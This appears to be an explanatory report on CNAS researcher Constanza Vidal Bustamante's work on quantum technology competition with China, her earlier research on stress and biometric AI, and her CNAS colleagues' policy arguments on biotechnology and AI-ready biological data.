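# Constanza Vidal Bustamante on technology competition with China, and the CNAS work on AI and biotechnology

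## Her career and what she has said about AI and biotechnology

Constanza M. Vidal Bustamante studies technology policy at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defence and foreign policy. She is a fellow in its Technology and National Security Program, where her subject is quantum policy, not biotechnology. According to the CNAS biography in Vidal Bustamante and Burke's *Quantum's Industrial Moment* (2026), she leads the center's quantum policy research and currently focuses on the supply chains, manufacturing capacity and infrastructure behind American quantum machines. *Constanza M. Vidal Bustamante*, her author page at the online national security journal Just Security, also lists space technology policy as part of her work. She is also an adjunct professor at Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service.

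The program she works in covers three fields: artificial intelligence, biotechnology and quantum information science. All three have military and civilian uses, and the United States and China compete in all of them. Because the program is so broad, some of her colleagues have written about AI and biology. Sam Howell, for instance, is one of five people CNAS lists on its quantum team and has also written on biological data for AI. CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy and states that its publications reflect only their authors' views. A paper on DNA synthesis by one of her colleagues, even one from the same program, therefore represents only that colleague's views.

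Biotechnology is the design and engineering of living systems and their parts for medicine, farming, manufacturing or defence. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2026) presents it as an emerging general-purpose technology, because bioengineers can grow whatever they learn to encode in DNA where and when someone needs it. In AI-enabled biological design, researchers use AI models to predict or propose proteins, genetic sequences or other biological parts. They train these models on biological data (biodata), which includes genetic sequences, protein structures, health records and other measurements of living things. Biosecurity means measures against the deliberate or accidental release or misuse of dangerous biological agents. One such measure is DNA synthesis screening, in which makers of custom DNA check each customer's order and identity. Quantum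 technologies are computers, sensors and networks that work by controlling the quantum states of atoms, light or circuits. Their enabling technologies are the lasers, cooling systems, materials and chip fabrication they depend on.

### From psychology to technology policy

Vidal Bustamante trained as a psychologist at Harvard. Her curriculum vitae lists a bachelor's degree in psychology in 2016, on the cognitive neuroscience track and with highest honours, and doctoral study in psychology from 2019 under Randy Buckner and Leah Somerville (Vidal Bustamante, 2023). She also holds a master's degree from Harvard.

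For her doctorate, she used smartphones and wearable sensors to study how everyday stress affects people's mood, sleep and social life. Her summary of this work, *Harnessing digital technology to uncover the dynamic effects of stress*, includes a year-long study of 49 first-year college students, published in 2022. Academic work was a common source of stress for all of them. A subgroup that reported social stress more often than the others also reported the most psychological distress at the end of the year. She and her co-authors concluded that sustained interpersonal stress might be a better warning sign than academic stress.

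A later paper took up a narrower question with the same 49 students. Stress and short sleep tend to occur together, but which comes first? Vidal Bustamante, Coombs and colleagues (2024), in *Precision Assessment of Real-World Associations Between Stress and Sleep Duration*, asked the students to rate their stress each evening on a five-point scale in a phone app and to wear a motion-sensing wristband day and night for an academic year. Six second-year students served as a pilot group, which brought the total to 55, and the median participant supplied 178 usable days. Earlier studies had mostly pooled many people over two weeks or less. The team instead fitted a separate linear model to each student:

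y_t = β0 + β1·x + β2·DayOfWeek_t + ε_t

Here y_t is the outcome on day t, x is the predictor on the same day or the day before, β1 is that student's slope, and ε_t is random error. The day-of-the-week term accounts for the weekly pattern of classes and weekends. Each day began with the night's sleep and ended with the evening survey, so pairing sleep with stress on the same day tested whether a short night came before a stressful day. Pairing sleep with the previous day's stress tested whether a stressful day came before a short night.

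In 45 of the 49 first-year students, more stress went with less sleep, but only 19 showed a statistically clear association. In eight of those, a stressful day preceded a short night; in five, a short night preceded a stressful day; and in six, both held. A conventional model that pools the group pulled the individual estimates towards zero and reversed the sign of some. The study is observational, so it cannot establish that stress causes lost sleep or the reverse. The sample was also selective, because the team excluded 19 of the 68 students who enrolled, nine of them for completing fewer than half of the surveys. The paper's more lasting contribution is probably its case for modelling people one at a time.

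She began moving into policy while she was a doctoral student. She became president of the Harvard Science Policy Group in 2022 and later worked as a student researcher at the Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs. In 2024 she held a Mirzayan Science and Technology Policy Fellowship at the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. On her personal page from that period, *About me*, she describes the fellowship as supporting initiatives on innovation and workforce development in semiconductors, medicine and other strategic fields.

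Just Security credits her with reports from her years at Belfer and the National Academies on the semiconductor workforce, the governance of digital technology, and the forces shaping American strategy for technology leadership. The last description fits a Belfer working paper from February 2024. Web searches under her name did not find the other two reports.

### Her writing on AI

Her most direct work on AI grew out of the same field as her doctorate. *Should machines be allowed to 'read our minds'?* (Vidal Bustamante, Alama-Maruta and colleagues, 2022) reviewed newer biometric software that tries to infer a person's stress, attention, mood or intention from their voice, gait, facial expression, heart rate or brain activity. More familiar biometric systems use a fingerprint or the geometry of a face to identify someone.

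Such systems were already on sale or in use. Amazon's original Halo wristband analysed the wearer's voice and labelled it with words such as "hesitant" or "stubborn". Schools in China had installed cameras that alerted teachers to inattentive pupils. Companies in several countries, including the United States, scored job applicants on intonation and facial expression.

The review's main objection is scientific. People express the same emotion differently from one another and across situations, and fear and anger do not necessarily produce distinct patterns in the body. Even careful researchers have trouble with the measuring devices. One who downloaded data from the same Apple Watch at two different times got two different datasets, probably because Apple had changed its algorithms in between. There is also no agreed standard for how much error a new device may have, so companies have considerable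 freedom to call their products validated.

The authors base an ethical argument on this weakness. If the inference is unreliable, an employer or border guard who relies on it judges people by involuntary signals and by intentions they never acted on. The errors may also affect some groups more than others, and the authors cite research in which emotion-recognition software attributed more negative emotion to Black faces than to white ones. Even accurate readings would leave some objections, because constant monitoring makes people behave less freely and accumulates intimate data that others can steal or exploit.

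Most of this was unregulated at the time. European data protection rules defined biometric data as data used to identify a person, so a system that inferred moods without identifying anyone could fall outside the definition. In the United States, the federal health privacy law covered healthcare providers, insurers and their business associates, but not most makers of fitness trackers. The Food and Drug Administration did not review "general wellness" products before sale if their makers made no medical claims. Vidal Bustamante and colleagues proposed broader legal definitions, opt-in consent, and checks on products' claims before and after they reach the market. They also wanted regulators to have the power to impose deterrent fines, and rules to be consistent across countries.

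The review mentions the scholars, campaign groups and European data protection authorities who wanted the EU's AI Act, then a draft, to ban emotion detection outright. It does not propose a ban itself, in order to keep medical research possible, provided patients consent and an ethics board oversees the work. In one study it cites, short phone surveys of psychiatric inpatients predicted suicide attempts in the month after discharge better than a traditional clinical assessment did. Vidal Bustamante's doctoral work was in the same line of research.

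The review is limited evidence of her current views on AI. She wrote it with three co-authors before she came to CNAS, and it is about software that classifies faces, voices and pulses. It does not cover general-purpose AI models or models that design proteins or genetic sequences. It does discuss sensitive data from human bodies, but as something to protect on behalf of the person it came from. It does not address a separate question in current arguments over biodata, which is whether a country should assemble biological data as a resource for training AI.

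The Belfer paper, *Unraveling the Political Dynamics Shaping the U.S. Strategy for Technology Leadership* (Vidal Bustamante and Calidas, 2024), is closer to her present work. She and Douglass Calidas, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, used the passage of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 to examine what American politicians agree on. The act provided $52 billion in subsidies for the semiconductor industry and authorised further money for research. They argued that national security has been the core of bipartisan support for a larger federal role in technology and will remain so. But they doubted that it would be enough to settle disputes over whether the strategy should also serve jobs and social goals, whether to build capacity at home or slow rivals down, and whether public money should stop at research or extend to factories.

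China is the main reason for the consensus they describe. They list the tools of Chinese industrial policy, including heavy subsidies, the purchase of foreign companies, industrial espionage, and a policy of turning commercial technology to military ends. They also note that the American share of world chip manufacturing fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2022, and they see "ominous signs" that the United States can no longer take its technological superiority for granted. They expected trade and financial restrictions on China to continue whoever won the 2024 presidential election.

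AI is a small part of this argument. The authors call it a dual-use technology, with both military and civilian applications, and write that such technologies already power automation and cyber warfare and will keep changing what armed forces can do. They also note that a 2023 executive order restricted American investment in Chinese AI systems for military or intelligence use. In these passages they discuss AI as part of the rivalry with China and do not propose how to regulate it or make it safe. Much of the paper describes the positions of legislators and economists without endorsing any of them.

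### Biotechnology

The same paper mentions biotechnology once, in a list of research fields that the CHIPS and Science Act authorised money for. Medicine comes up in two other places. Pharmaceuticals were among the four product groups whose supply chains the Biden administration reviewed first, and the paper uses the government's guaranteed contracts with COVID-19 vaccine makers as an example of how a state can reduce the risk of building new production. Vidal Bustamante and Calidas call that vaccine programme successful, but they are discussing a way of financing industry, so the remark hardly amounts to a view on biotechnology policy.

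On her personal page, *About me*, Vidal Bustamante describes herself as a researcher of "foundational and emerging technologies (semiconductors, AI, biotech)" for the Belfer Center. Her curriculum vitae of August 2023 listed stress, adolescence, psychopathology and wearable technology among her research interests and did not mention biotechnology, and her CNAS biography of March 2026 focuses on quantum technology. Biotechnology therefore appears in her account of her own work only for a short time around 2024. Her page indicates that she studied the field but gives no opinion on how governments should fund, regulate or secure it.

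The other link is an expert panel on AI, biotechnology, semiconductors and quantum computing. CNAS announced her participation in a notice dated 13 November 2025, *U.S.-China Technology Competition* (2025), which directed readers to the American Leadership Initiative, a policy organisation, for the video. Three web searches found neither a recording nor a transcript. The panel had several speakers and the notice does not quote her, so she may have talked only about quantum, which is her job, or ranged more widely. CNAS links to other publications below the notice, including Howell's article on biodata, but these do not record what she told the panel.

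Her own later CNAS reports and podcast interviews, such as CNAS's *Quantum 201* (2026), concern competition with China in quantum technology. No statement by her on biosecurity, DNA synthesis screening or AI-enabled biological design turned up in her papers, her biographies or web searches under her name. However, the searches did not cover news archives, and CNAS lists Politico, *Nature*, the *Washington Examiner* and Inside Defense among the outlets that have carried her analysis.

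## Her reports and interviews on quantum competition with China

Vidal Bustamante argues in her reports and interviews that the United States leads in much of quantum science but may fail to build the industry that turns it into working machines. She makes this argument most fully in *Quantum's Industrial Moment*, which CNAS published on 12 March 2026. She wrote it with John Burke, a physicist who formerly directed quantum science at the US Department of Defense. They expect quantum sensors and computers to move out of the laboratory over the next three to five years, and they think the countries able to manufacture them at scale will take most of the economic and military benefit. They point to semiconductors as an industry whose factories America lost and has struggled to win back.

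A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which, unlike ordinary bits, can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures them. Heat, vibration and stray fields easily destroy that state, so much of the machine is equipment for keeping them out. Engineers have not settled on one design, so there is no single quantum supply chain. IBM and Google make qubits from superconducting circuits, which need refrigerators colder than outer space. Other companies use particles of light, or single atoms that they cool and control with finely tuned lasers.

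### Why suppliers do not invest

Vidal Bustamante and Burke describe a loop that holds back the supply of quantum parts. Few customers buy quantum machines, and their orders are spread across several incompatible designs. A laser maker sees a tiny market for a part that must meet much tighter tolerances than its ordinary products, so it makes small bespoke batches instead of investing in a production line. The parts are expensive, slow to arrive and unreliable in industrial use. Quantum companies then pay more and progress more slowly, which makes their machines less attractive to customers and keeps demand for parts small.

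Their best example is Vixar, a Minnesota company that was once the only commercial American source of the chip-sized lasers used in compact quantum clocks. The world bought about 50,000 of these lasers a year, a quantity manufacturers can cut from roughly ten wafers. After ams OSRAM acquired Vixar in 2018, it dropped the quantum line to focus on lasers for facial recognition in smartphones, a market of hundreds of millions. Quantum companies often respond to such losses by making parts themselves. This protects each company for a while, but several repeat the same research, and independent suppliers lose the customers they need to survive.

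Between the 2019 and 2024 fiscal years, the federal government put about $5.1 billion into quantum research and development, of which $0.61 billion, or 12 percent, went to the budget heading that covers lasers, cooling and manufacturing techniques. Because that heading also includes unrelated work, such as studies of cybersecurity risk, Vidal Bustamante and Burke estimate that enabling technologies received less than 12 percent, and probably much less. The figure excludes federal money that suppliers receive indirectly. When a computer company spends a federal grant on lasers, the money counts as computing. Vidal Bustamante and Burke argue that this indirect route has failed to build a supplier base, but the budget table alone does not prove this.

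They also cite forecasts that the combined market for quantum computing and sensing will grow from about $3 billion in 2027 to $35 billion or more by 2035, which implies growth of about 36 percent a year. Many suppliers would have reason to expand without public help if investors believed these forecasts, but new production lines will have few customers if the forecasts prove too optimistic.

### Two materials

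Helium-3 is an example of how the authors reason from a component to a policy. Superconducting quantum computers run at a few thousandths of a degree above absolute zero, and dilution refrigerators cool them to that temperature in stages. In the last stage, helium-3 absorbs heat as it passes from a nearly pure layer into one diluted by helium-4, the common form of helium. Helium-3 comes mainly from the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen held in nuclear weapons stockpiles.

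Each refrigerator needs 10 to 100 litres of the gas, at $2,500 to $3,000 a litre, so the gas alone costs $25,000 to $300,000. Buyers wait six to twelve months for it. The US Department of Energy's program supplies about 8,000 to 10,000 litres a year, and a Canadian source that opened in 2022 adds an estimated 5,000 to 10,000. Nuclear-security agencies, physics laboratories and developers of medical imaging compete for the same supply.

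In ChinaTalk's *The Quantum Industrial Base*, an interview from April 2026, Vidal Bustamante said that the helium supply would probably last for the next few years, but she is concerned about larger machines. The best refrigerators hold around 1,000 qubits, and a useful computer may need a million. She and Burke estimate that such a computer would need dozens or even hundreds of linked refrigerators, but their own figures imply about a thousand. Fifty refrigerators would need at most 5,000 litres of helium, while a thousand would need 10,000 to 100,000 litres, which is one to more than ten years of the American supply.

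They propose that the government recover helium-3 from old neutron detectors, which border agencies installed in the early 2000s and can now replace with models that do not use it. They estimate this would cover American quantum demand for nearly a decade. They also want the Department of Energy to set aside a reserve for quantum users and fund refrigerators that need less of the gas. Adding refrigerators alone will not work, because the cables between qubits carry in heat that the system must remove.

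The shortage of thin-film lithium niobate is a manufacturing problem. Chips that control laser light use very flat wafers of this crystal. A company in Ohio grows the bulk crystal, but no American producer makes the wafers on a commercial scale. Two Chinese firms, CASTECH and NanoLN, dominate the market along with Japan's Sumitomo Metal Mining and NTT. American customers have recently faced restrictions. Vidal Bustamante and Burke estimate that $100 million to $300 million would establish domestic crystal growth and wafer processing. They suggest using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government support industries vital to security, and money from the CHIPS and Science Act. Because Japanese firms also supply the market, the United States does not depend entirely on China, which strengthens their case for relying on allies in the meantime.

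### What she and Burke recommend

Most of their other proposals are meant to break the loop at a particular point. Federal agencies would buy quantum computers for scientific research, and sensors for navigation where GPS does not work, so that suppliers have orders while private demand is small. Research programs would fund suppliers and computer makers as teams with shared milestones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the national laboratories would run shared test facilities, because the equipment to prove a laser is reliable can cost a start-up hundreds of thousands of dollars.

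The authors want quantum chips to be made on production lines inside existing commercial foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. They estimate that a few hundred million dollars of public money could start such lines for superconducting and semiconductor qubits. University and national laboratory facilities can make prototypes but lack the capacity and process control for regular production.

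The proposed reserves would also hold purified silicon, rubidium and caesium. The quantities are small. The United States uses less than a kilogram a year of the relevant rubidium isotope, but it cannot enrich the isotope domestically and relies heavily on Russia. The report recommends that, until domestic production grows, American companies keep their access to allied facilities such as imec, a Belgian research centre that already makes quantum chips on industrial equipment. It also proposes offering Europe lower tariffs in return for access to its publicly funded quantum programs, which increasingly exclude American suppliers.

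The authors warn that if the government takes shares in the companies it funds, strong companies that can raise money elsewhere may refuse those terms, leaving the government with the weakest applicants. They would prefer the government to use equity selectively, alongside loans, guarantees and production incentives. They give costs for several proposals but no total, and they do not rank the proposals by value for money. Vidal Bustamante told ChinaTalk that the solutions were "preliminary".

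### How she compares the two countries

Vidal Bustamante and Burke write that China leads the world in quantum communications and has reached "near parity" with the United States in computing and sensing. They say the United States is stronger in innovation and has the advantage in its concentration of quantum companies, while China is better at combining research with manufacturing. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 puts quantum first among its "future industries". In 2025, China's industry ministry set 17 quantum tasks to finish by 2026, including a refrigerator comparable to the best Western models.

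In the ChinaTalk interview, she said that local governments often set contest targets that match the best Western machine and allow about a year to reach them. She takes these contests seriously because they provide steady demand, and even if most entries fail, one success in a thousand may be enough. She thinks the American strength lies in officials at agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, who have enough technical knowledge to design a few good programs. According to CNAS's summary (2025) of an earlier interview, on the Superposition Guy's Podcast in September 2025, she contrasted a state-led Chinese model built for scale with an American one that starts from science and leaves private companies to bring it to market.

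"Near parity" is the most doubtful part of this comparison. *How Innovative Is China in Quantum?* (2024), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, put China well behind in computing and found each country ahead in some kinds of sensing. China may have caught up in the eighteen months between the two reports, but Vidal Bustamante herself told ChinaTalk that China's new computing start-ups, which work on a widening range of designs, were probably not very close to their American counterparts. She was worried about how quickly they were moving. Her case for urgency requires only that speed, and she and Burke don't provide enough evidence to establish parity in computing.

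### Sensors and networks

CNAS's *Atomic Advantage* (2025), which Vidal Bustamante wrote alone, makes the case for quantum sensors. GPS signals are faint, so an adversary can jam or fake them. A sensor that measures time or motion from the behaviour of atoms could let a ship or aircraft track its position without a satellite. In the Just Security version of a related article, *A Strategic Bet to Advance America's Quantum Leadership*, she adds that such sensors emit no signal and work in any weather. She also warns there that weak investment, irregular demand and a fragile supply chain could keep prototypes in the laboratory. She and Burke later identified the same problems across the whole quantum industry. Sensors make these problems more urgent, because she expects sensors to need lasers in large quantities sooner than quantum computers will.

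*The Entanglement Edge* (Vidal Bustamante and Peirce, 2026), her report on quantum networks with former CNAS research assistant Morgan Peirce, is more sceptical about copying China. It examines technologies that send quantum states from one place to another. The most mature of these is quantum key distribution, in which two parties use particles of light to agree on a secret key for encrypting messages. Anyone who intercepts the light disturbs it, so the parties can detect the intrusion.

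China has built more than 10,000 kilometres of fibre for quantum key distribution, reaching 80 cities, but Vidal Bustamante and Peirce regard the technology as niche at best. It cannot confirm who is at the other end, so users still need ordinary cryptography. Light fades in fibre, and the relay stations that extend the range are points where a key can leak. Researchers have also broken commercial systems by exploiting hardware flaws. Vidal Bustamante and Peirce prefer post-quantum cryptography, new mathematical codes that run as software on existing networks and that experts believe quantum computers cannot break. An advisory body to the Chinese government took a similar view in November 2025, writing that such codes meet security requirements in most cases.

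Vidal Bustamante and Peirce give priority to connecting quantum processors inside a single data centre. The links depend on entanglement, a correlation between particles that lets separate processors work as one machine. Every joint operation uses up an entangled connection, so a large computer would need tens of thousands to millions of them per second, each at least 98 or 99 percent faithful to the ideal. Experiments with trapped ions have reached 97 percent. Speed is the harder problem, because fewer than 1 percent of attempts succeed and current rates can be several hundred times too low. For networks between cities, Vidal Bustamante and Peirce recommend modest research funding and direct comparison with conventional alternatives before anyone builds at scale. They also call for common definitions and benchmarks, secure supplies of shared components, and a faster move to post-quantum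 cryptography.

*The Quantum Security Clock Is Ticking*, a commentary on the military news site Defense Post, takes the opposite view of American restraint. It blames a 2020 National Security Agency decision against key distribution for holding the country back, and calls for investment in entanglement-based networks. Vidal Bustamante and Peirce want entanglement research too, so the disagreement is partly about pace. They also report that in February 2026 a Chinese team demonstrated an advanced form of key distribution over 100 kilometres of fibre and that no American group had done anything comparable, which supports the commentary's case. The equipment for that experiment overlaps with what long-distance networks of quantum computers would need.

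### Tariffs, export controls and research security

In *Accelerate America's Quantum Technology Leadership*, listed on the CNAS quantum page, she urged the Trump administration to both advance and protect American quantum technology. Her later comments show how the two aims can conflict. Between 2020 and early 2024, the United States and its partners introduced export controls on quantum equipment, including dilution refrigerators. Chinese companies then began announcing their own refrigerators, and she told ChinaTalk that the policy "seems to have backfired". Later in the interview she added that China was not yet producing in volume or matching the leading Western makers, and that it might have built the industry anyway, only later. The timing fits her explanation that the controls spurred Chinese development, but does not prove it.

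Vidal Bustamante opposes broad tariffs because many American quantum companies depend on European parts that no one makes in the United States. Some of these parts cost millions of dollars each, so even a modest tariff can cost a company as much as an engineer's annual salary. Her *Washington Examiner* article, *Don't let tariffs ruin America's Quantum leadership*, calls for targeted relief combined with investment in domestic suppliers and regional quantum hubs.

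American universities and companies can import Chinese lasers for research with little or no tariff. Vidal Bustamante told ChinaTalk that the United States should stop letting them in, though she admitted that the industry would dislike the idea. When Chris Miller, a co-host, asked where to draw the line, she gave priority to sophisticated parts with wide strategic uses, such as lasers, over much simpler components. She conceded that she had no precise line. Zachary Yerushalmi, another co-host, whose organisation Elevate runs a chip fabrication facility, then brought up the cost to research. A Chinese wiring assembly for a refrigerator sells for about a tenth of the American price, so a laboratory forced to buy American could run far fewer experiments.

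She and Burke are similarly selective about research security. They recommend stronger protection of intellectual property, with controls focused on the riskiest channels and coordinated with allies so that trusted researchers can still work together.

### Evidence and objections

*Quantum's Industrial Moment* takes its spending figures from a federal committee and its Chinese industrial targets from government documents and analysts. Other claims are harder for readers to check because they draw on a private roundtable in July 2025 and more than 30 interviews with people in government, industry and universities. The roundtable and interviews are useful for learning about delivery times and failed suppliers, which companies seldom disclose, but some of the people consulted work in an industry that would gain from the spending.

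PreciLasers, a Shanghai company, sells lasers very similar to Western ones at lower prices. According to its own website, it grew out of the state-funded Chinese Academy of Sciences and holds official designations that can bring subsidies. American quantum executives suggest that it may have copied Western products, which Vidal Bustamante and Burke present only as a possibility.

Burke has a commercial interest in the subject. He is chief product officer of Beacon Photonics, a start-up that develops integrated photonics (chips that guide and control light). CNAS (2025) disclosed the post when he joined as an adjunct fellow, and his biography in the report also mentions it. The report recommends public support for the same kind of technology and includes a picture of a Beacon device. This does not make the findings wrong. Readers can check who sells lithium niobate wafers, and the report also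 calls for refrigeration and other equipment outside Beacon's field. His interest matters more for the report's judgements of priority, such as how much money photonics should receive compared with software or training, which are left largely unexamined.

A critic of industrial policy could agree that the loop exists but still oppose the remedy. Investors may be holding back because nobody has yet built a commercially useful quantum computer, and a thin supply chain would then be a reasonable response to uncertainty. Private companies do build capacity when they see a use for it. PsiQuantum has paid for a photonic chip line at a GlobalFoundries plant in New York, and IonQ bought the chipmaker SkyWater for $1.8 billion. Vidal Bustamante and Burke reply that such lines mainly serve one company and leave smaller developers without access.

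Yerushalmi supports public funding where markets fail, but he warned on ChinaTalk that governments can easily choose badly, citing China's heavy spending on quantum key distribution. Vidal Bustamante said she would let the market decide which design should win if there were no rivalry with China. Because there is one, she wants American companies to lead in as many designs as possible, since a cheaper Chinese machine could overtake the first successful American one. Her argument therefore depends heavily on the race with China. She also described the race's finish line as moving, which makes it hard to say when public support should end.

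American policy was already moving toward Vidal Bustamante's position when her March report appeared. In a May 2026 report, she and Peirce describe a draft bill from early that year to renew the National Quantum Initiative Act, the 2018 law that expanded federal quantum research. The bill would authorise prize competitions, supply-chain assessments and new research centres at NIST. DARPA also launched a program in 2026 to connect different kinds of qubits. It offers each participant up to $2 million over two years, which they consider too little. The timing gives no reason to think the March report led to either step, and the May report does not cover later action on the bill.

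### AI, medicine and biology in her quantum work

AI is a small part of these reports. Vidal Bustamante and Burke mention AI data centres as another market for photonic chips. They also cite the smuggling of advanced AI chips as a precedent for how Chinese suppliers might hide where their products come from.

Vidal Bustamante's work on quantum technology mentions medicine mainly as a possible application. The same authors expect early uses of quantum computers in materials science and pharmaceuticals within a few years, and Vidal Bustamante and Peirce list drug discovery among the fields the computers could eventually transform. They also suggest that feeding measurements from a quantum sensor directly into a quantum computer might improve biomedical sensing, although nobody has yet done this. *A Strategic Bet to Advance America's Quantum Leadership* lists pharmaceuticals among the industries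 that stand to gain, and biomedical diagnostics among the uses of sensors. None of these passages discusses how governments should regulate biotechnology, share biological data or prevent its misuse.

Yerushalmi made the only extended comparison with biotechnology. At the end of the ChinaTalk interview, he likened the competing qubit designs to the many approaches to treating cancer, and Vidal Bustamante did not pursue the comparison. Her reports and interviews on quantum contain no biotechnology recommendations, although according to her CNAS staff page she has contributed to the center's biotechnology policy work as well as leading its quantum portfolio.

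## What her CNAS colleagues argue about AI, biotechnology and biosecurity

CNAS's main papers on AI and biology come from the program Vidal Bustamante works in, but other people wrote them, and the views in each are its authors' alone.

Two of those authors, Vivek Chilukuri and Hannah Kelley, also worked on the center's Task Force on Biotechnology and American Competitiveness, which CNAS (2024) says it launched in November 2022. Michael Chertoff, a former Secretary of Homeland Security, chairs it. Chilukuri is its executive director, and Kelley did its research. Its members include university scientists, former officials, and staff of Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, and Ginkgo Bioworks, which engineers microbes for other companies. Both companies could gain from the federal spending that Chilukuri and Kelley recommend. CNAS's published list for the task force does not include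 Vidal Bustamante.

### "Biopower" and competition with China

In CNAS's *Biopower* (2025), Chilukuri, who directs the program, and Kelley, then a research associate, argued for competing with China. "Biopower" is their own term for a nation's "capacity to harness emerging biotechnologies to enhance national and economic security", according to CNAS's announcement (2025).

Her colleagues consider the United States the leading biopower. It has the strongest research institutes, the most private investment, a large pool of talent and a network of democratic allies. But they think China could overtake it. Chinese scholars rank second in the world for biomedical papers and lead in high-impact research on biofuels and biomanufacturing (the use of living cells to make products). In synthetic biology, China produces more than three times as much high-impact research as the United States. It has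 also passed the United States in trials of CAR T-cell therapy, a cancer treatment that uses engineered immune cells, and it exports about 40 percent of the world's active pharmaceutical ingredients.

These figures measure different things. Paper counts show where research is strong, but not who will turn it into products, and many of the exported ingredients are ordinary chemicals for which new biotechnology matters little. Chilukuri and Kelley are also inconsistent about their largest number. Their first chapter cites a McKinsey estimate that biotechnology could add up to $4 trillion a year between 2030 and 2040, but their summary gives the estimate as $4 trillion a year for the next 20 years.

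Chilukuri and Kelley's national security case does not depend on that number. They argue that a country with a strong biotechnology industry can develop vaccines quickly in a pandemic without depending on a rival for them. It can also shorten military supply chains by making fuel, armour and chemicals at home from crops and waste. They expect economic and climate benefits too, and they want democracies to set the rules on genetic privacy and human gene editing before China does. They concede that the United States cannot beat China in every sector and that some of the breakthroughs they describe may be decades away.

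They ask for at least $20 billion in new federal funding. Much of it would go to defence, energy, farming and manufacturing, because medicine already receives heavy public and private funding. They also want immigration reform to attract scientists, common federal definitions of biotechnology, and a single office where companies can deal with all their regulators. Internationally, they propose a global summit on biotechnology safety and public red lines for unacceptable research.

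Chilukuri expanded on some of these ideas five days later in CNAS's *Make America the Biopower* (2025), a memo to the incoming Trump administration. He recommended raising defence spending on biomanufacturing from $1.27 billion over five years to $5 billion over ten, which would roughly double the annual rate. He also wanted a merged office to replace the system in which three federal agencies have shared regulation of biotechnology since 1986. This would spare small companies some paperwork, but the office would have to combine expertise in medicines, pesticides and crops that now sits in separate agencies, and the memo does not explain how.

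The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a bipartisan body that Congress created to advise it, issued a more urgent warning in April 2025. The United States must act within three years or risk a setback from which it may never recover, according to the summary in *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report* from CSIS, another Washington think tank.

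### Why biological data might limit AI

*AI-Ready Biodata Is America's Next Strategic Infrastructure* (Holko, Wilbanks and Howell, 2026), published in the national security publication War on the Rocks, argues that biological data is the "binding constraint" on AI for biology, though computing power, talent and capital are also needed. Michelle Holko, like Howell, is affiliated with CNAS, and John Wilbanks has worked on health data at companies and research institutes. A model learns patterns from examples, and more computing power will not make up for examples that cover few populations or growing conditions, or that laboratories recorded inconsistently.

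AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, both supports and complicates this claim. It learned largely from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971 whose curators check and standardise the structures that scientists deposit, though Holko and colleagues describe its training data as "found" data that nobody had organised for AI. This well-kept archive made AlphaFold possible, which strengthens their case for public investment. But researchers had used the archive for years without comparable results, and it took a better algorithm to get them. Data is more plausibly the main limit in fields that have no such archive, including much of agriculture and industrial fermentation.

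The authors find four separate faults in American data:

- Many genomic datasets come disproportionately from people of European ancestry, so models trained on them work less well for others.
- Records are often noisy or lack notes on how a laboratory produced them, and a model can mistake a difference between laboratories for a difference in biology.
- Repositories use different formats and vocabularies, so researchers must spend time and money to combine them.
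- Large collections attract thieves and spies, while scattered ones leave nobody clearly responsible for security.

Fixing one fault does not fix the rest. A perfectly formatted dataset can still leave out most of the world's population.

Her CNAS colleagues argue that China's advantage is coordination. National plans link biotechnology, data and AI, and the China National GeneBank DataBase offers storage, sharing and analysis in one place. BGI Group, a Chinese genomics company, processes large volumes of genetic data through prenatal tests, in a domestic market worth about $608 million in 2023. The United States also has excellent public repositories, such as GenBank, and China regularly imports data from them. But they were built for open scientific access rather than for training AI or supplying industry.

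Holko and colleagues also describe weaknesses in the Chinese system. Data has grown faster than officials can check or integrate it, standards differ, and strict reviews of cross-border transfers make it harder to work with foreign scientists. The size of the prenatal testing market shows that companies collect a lot of data, but not that the data has produced better AI. The article names no Chinese model that outperforms an American one because of its data, so the data advantage is still a forecast.

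They want Congress to direct the Department of Energy, working with NIST and the National Institutes of Health, to commission large datasets that follow subjects over many years. They also propose turning pilot projects in the 2026 defence authorisation law into binding standards for all federally funded biological data. The cost would be tens of billions of dollars over a decade, which they compare with the roughly $27 billion the government requested for biodefence in 2026 alone.

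Holko and colleagues concede to critics that private companies often do this better in narrow fields, but argue that companies pay for data they can own and soon profit from, which leaves gaps in long studies and in data that several industries could share. They say less about the critics' other worry, that standards set too early could slow innovation.

A related article in Just Security, *America's Key to Biotechnology Leadership?* (2026), appeared a month earlier, in February. The two share an argument and several near-identical sentences, which suggests at least one common author. The byline is unconfirmed, so the article's views cannot safely be attributed to Howell, Vidal Bustamante or anyone else. The article adds that sequencing the same protein again from thousands of well-known species gives a model little extra information, yet costs as much as collecting something new.

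### The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act

On 12 March 2026, three days after the War on the Rocks article, Senators Todd Young and Ben Ray Luján introduced the bipartisan *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act*, which would carry out part of this program. Ro Khanna and Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill in the U.S. House the same day. Young chairs the NSCEB and Holko has advised it, so the article and the bill are not independent signs of support for the idea.

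The bill would give NIST two years to define "artificial intelligence-ready" biological data and set standards for it. The standards would apply to "qualified" federally funded research, a category NIST would define by factors such as grant size and the researchers' expertise. Within the same two years, each funding agency would have a policy requiring such research to produce AI-ready data, and the requirement would have to come with enough funding for researchers to meet it. The data could include failed experiments, which scientists seldom publish but which can teach a model what does not work.

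Several provisions limit the burden on laboratories. NIST would have to test the standards on real datasets, report their costs and benefits to Congress, and avoid requiring more than a recipient's resources allow. Congress's auditors would review the results within five years, and the section would expire after ten. The first test is due a year after enactment, but the standards are not due until a year later, so NIST would have to finish them early or test drafts.

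NSCEB's summary, *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act of 2026* (2026), says researchers now spend time curating data that they could spend on new work. The bill addresses that problem directly, but it would not commission the large datasets that Holko and colleagues consider essential. Better formatting also cannot correct a dataset that sampled the wrong people or plants.

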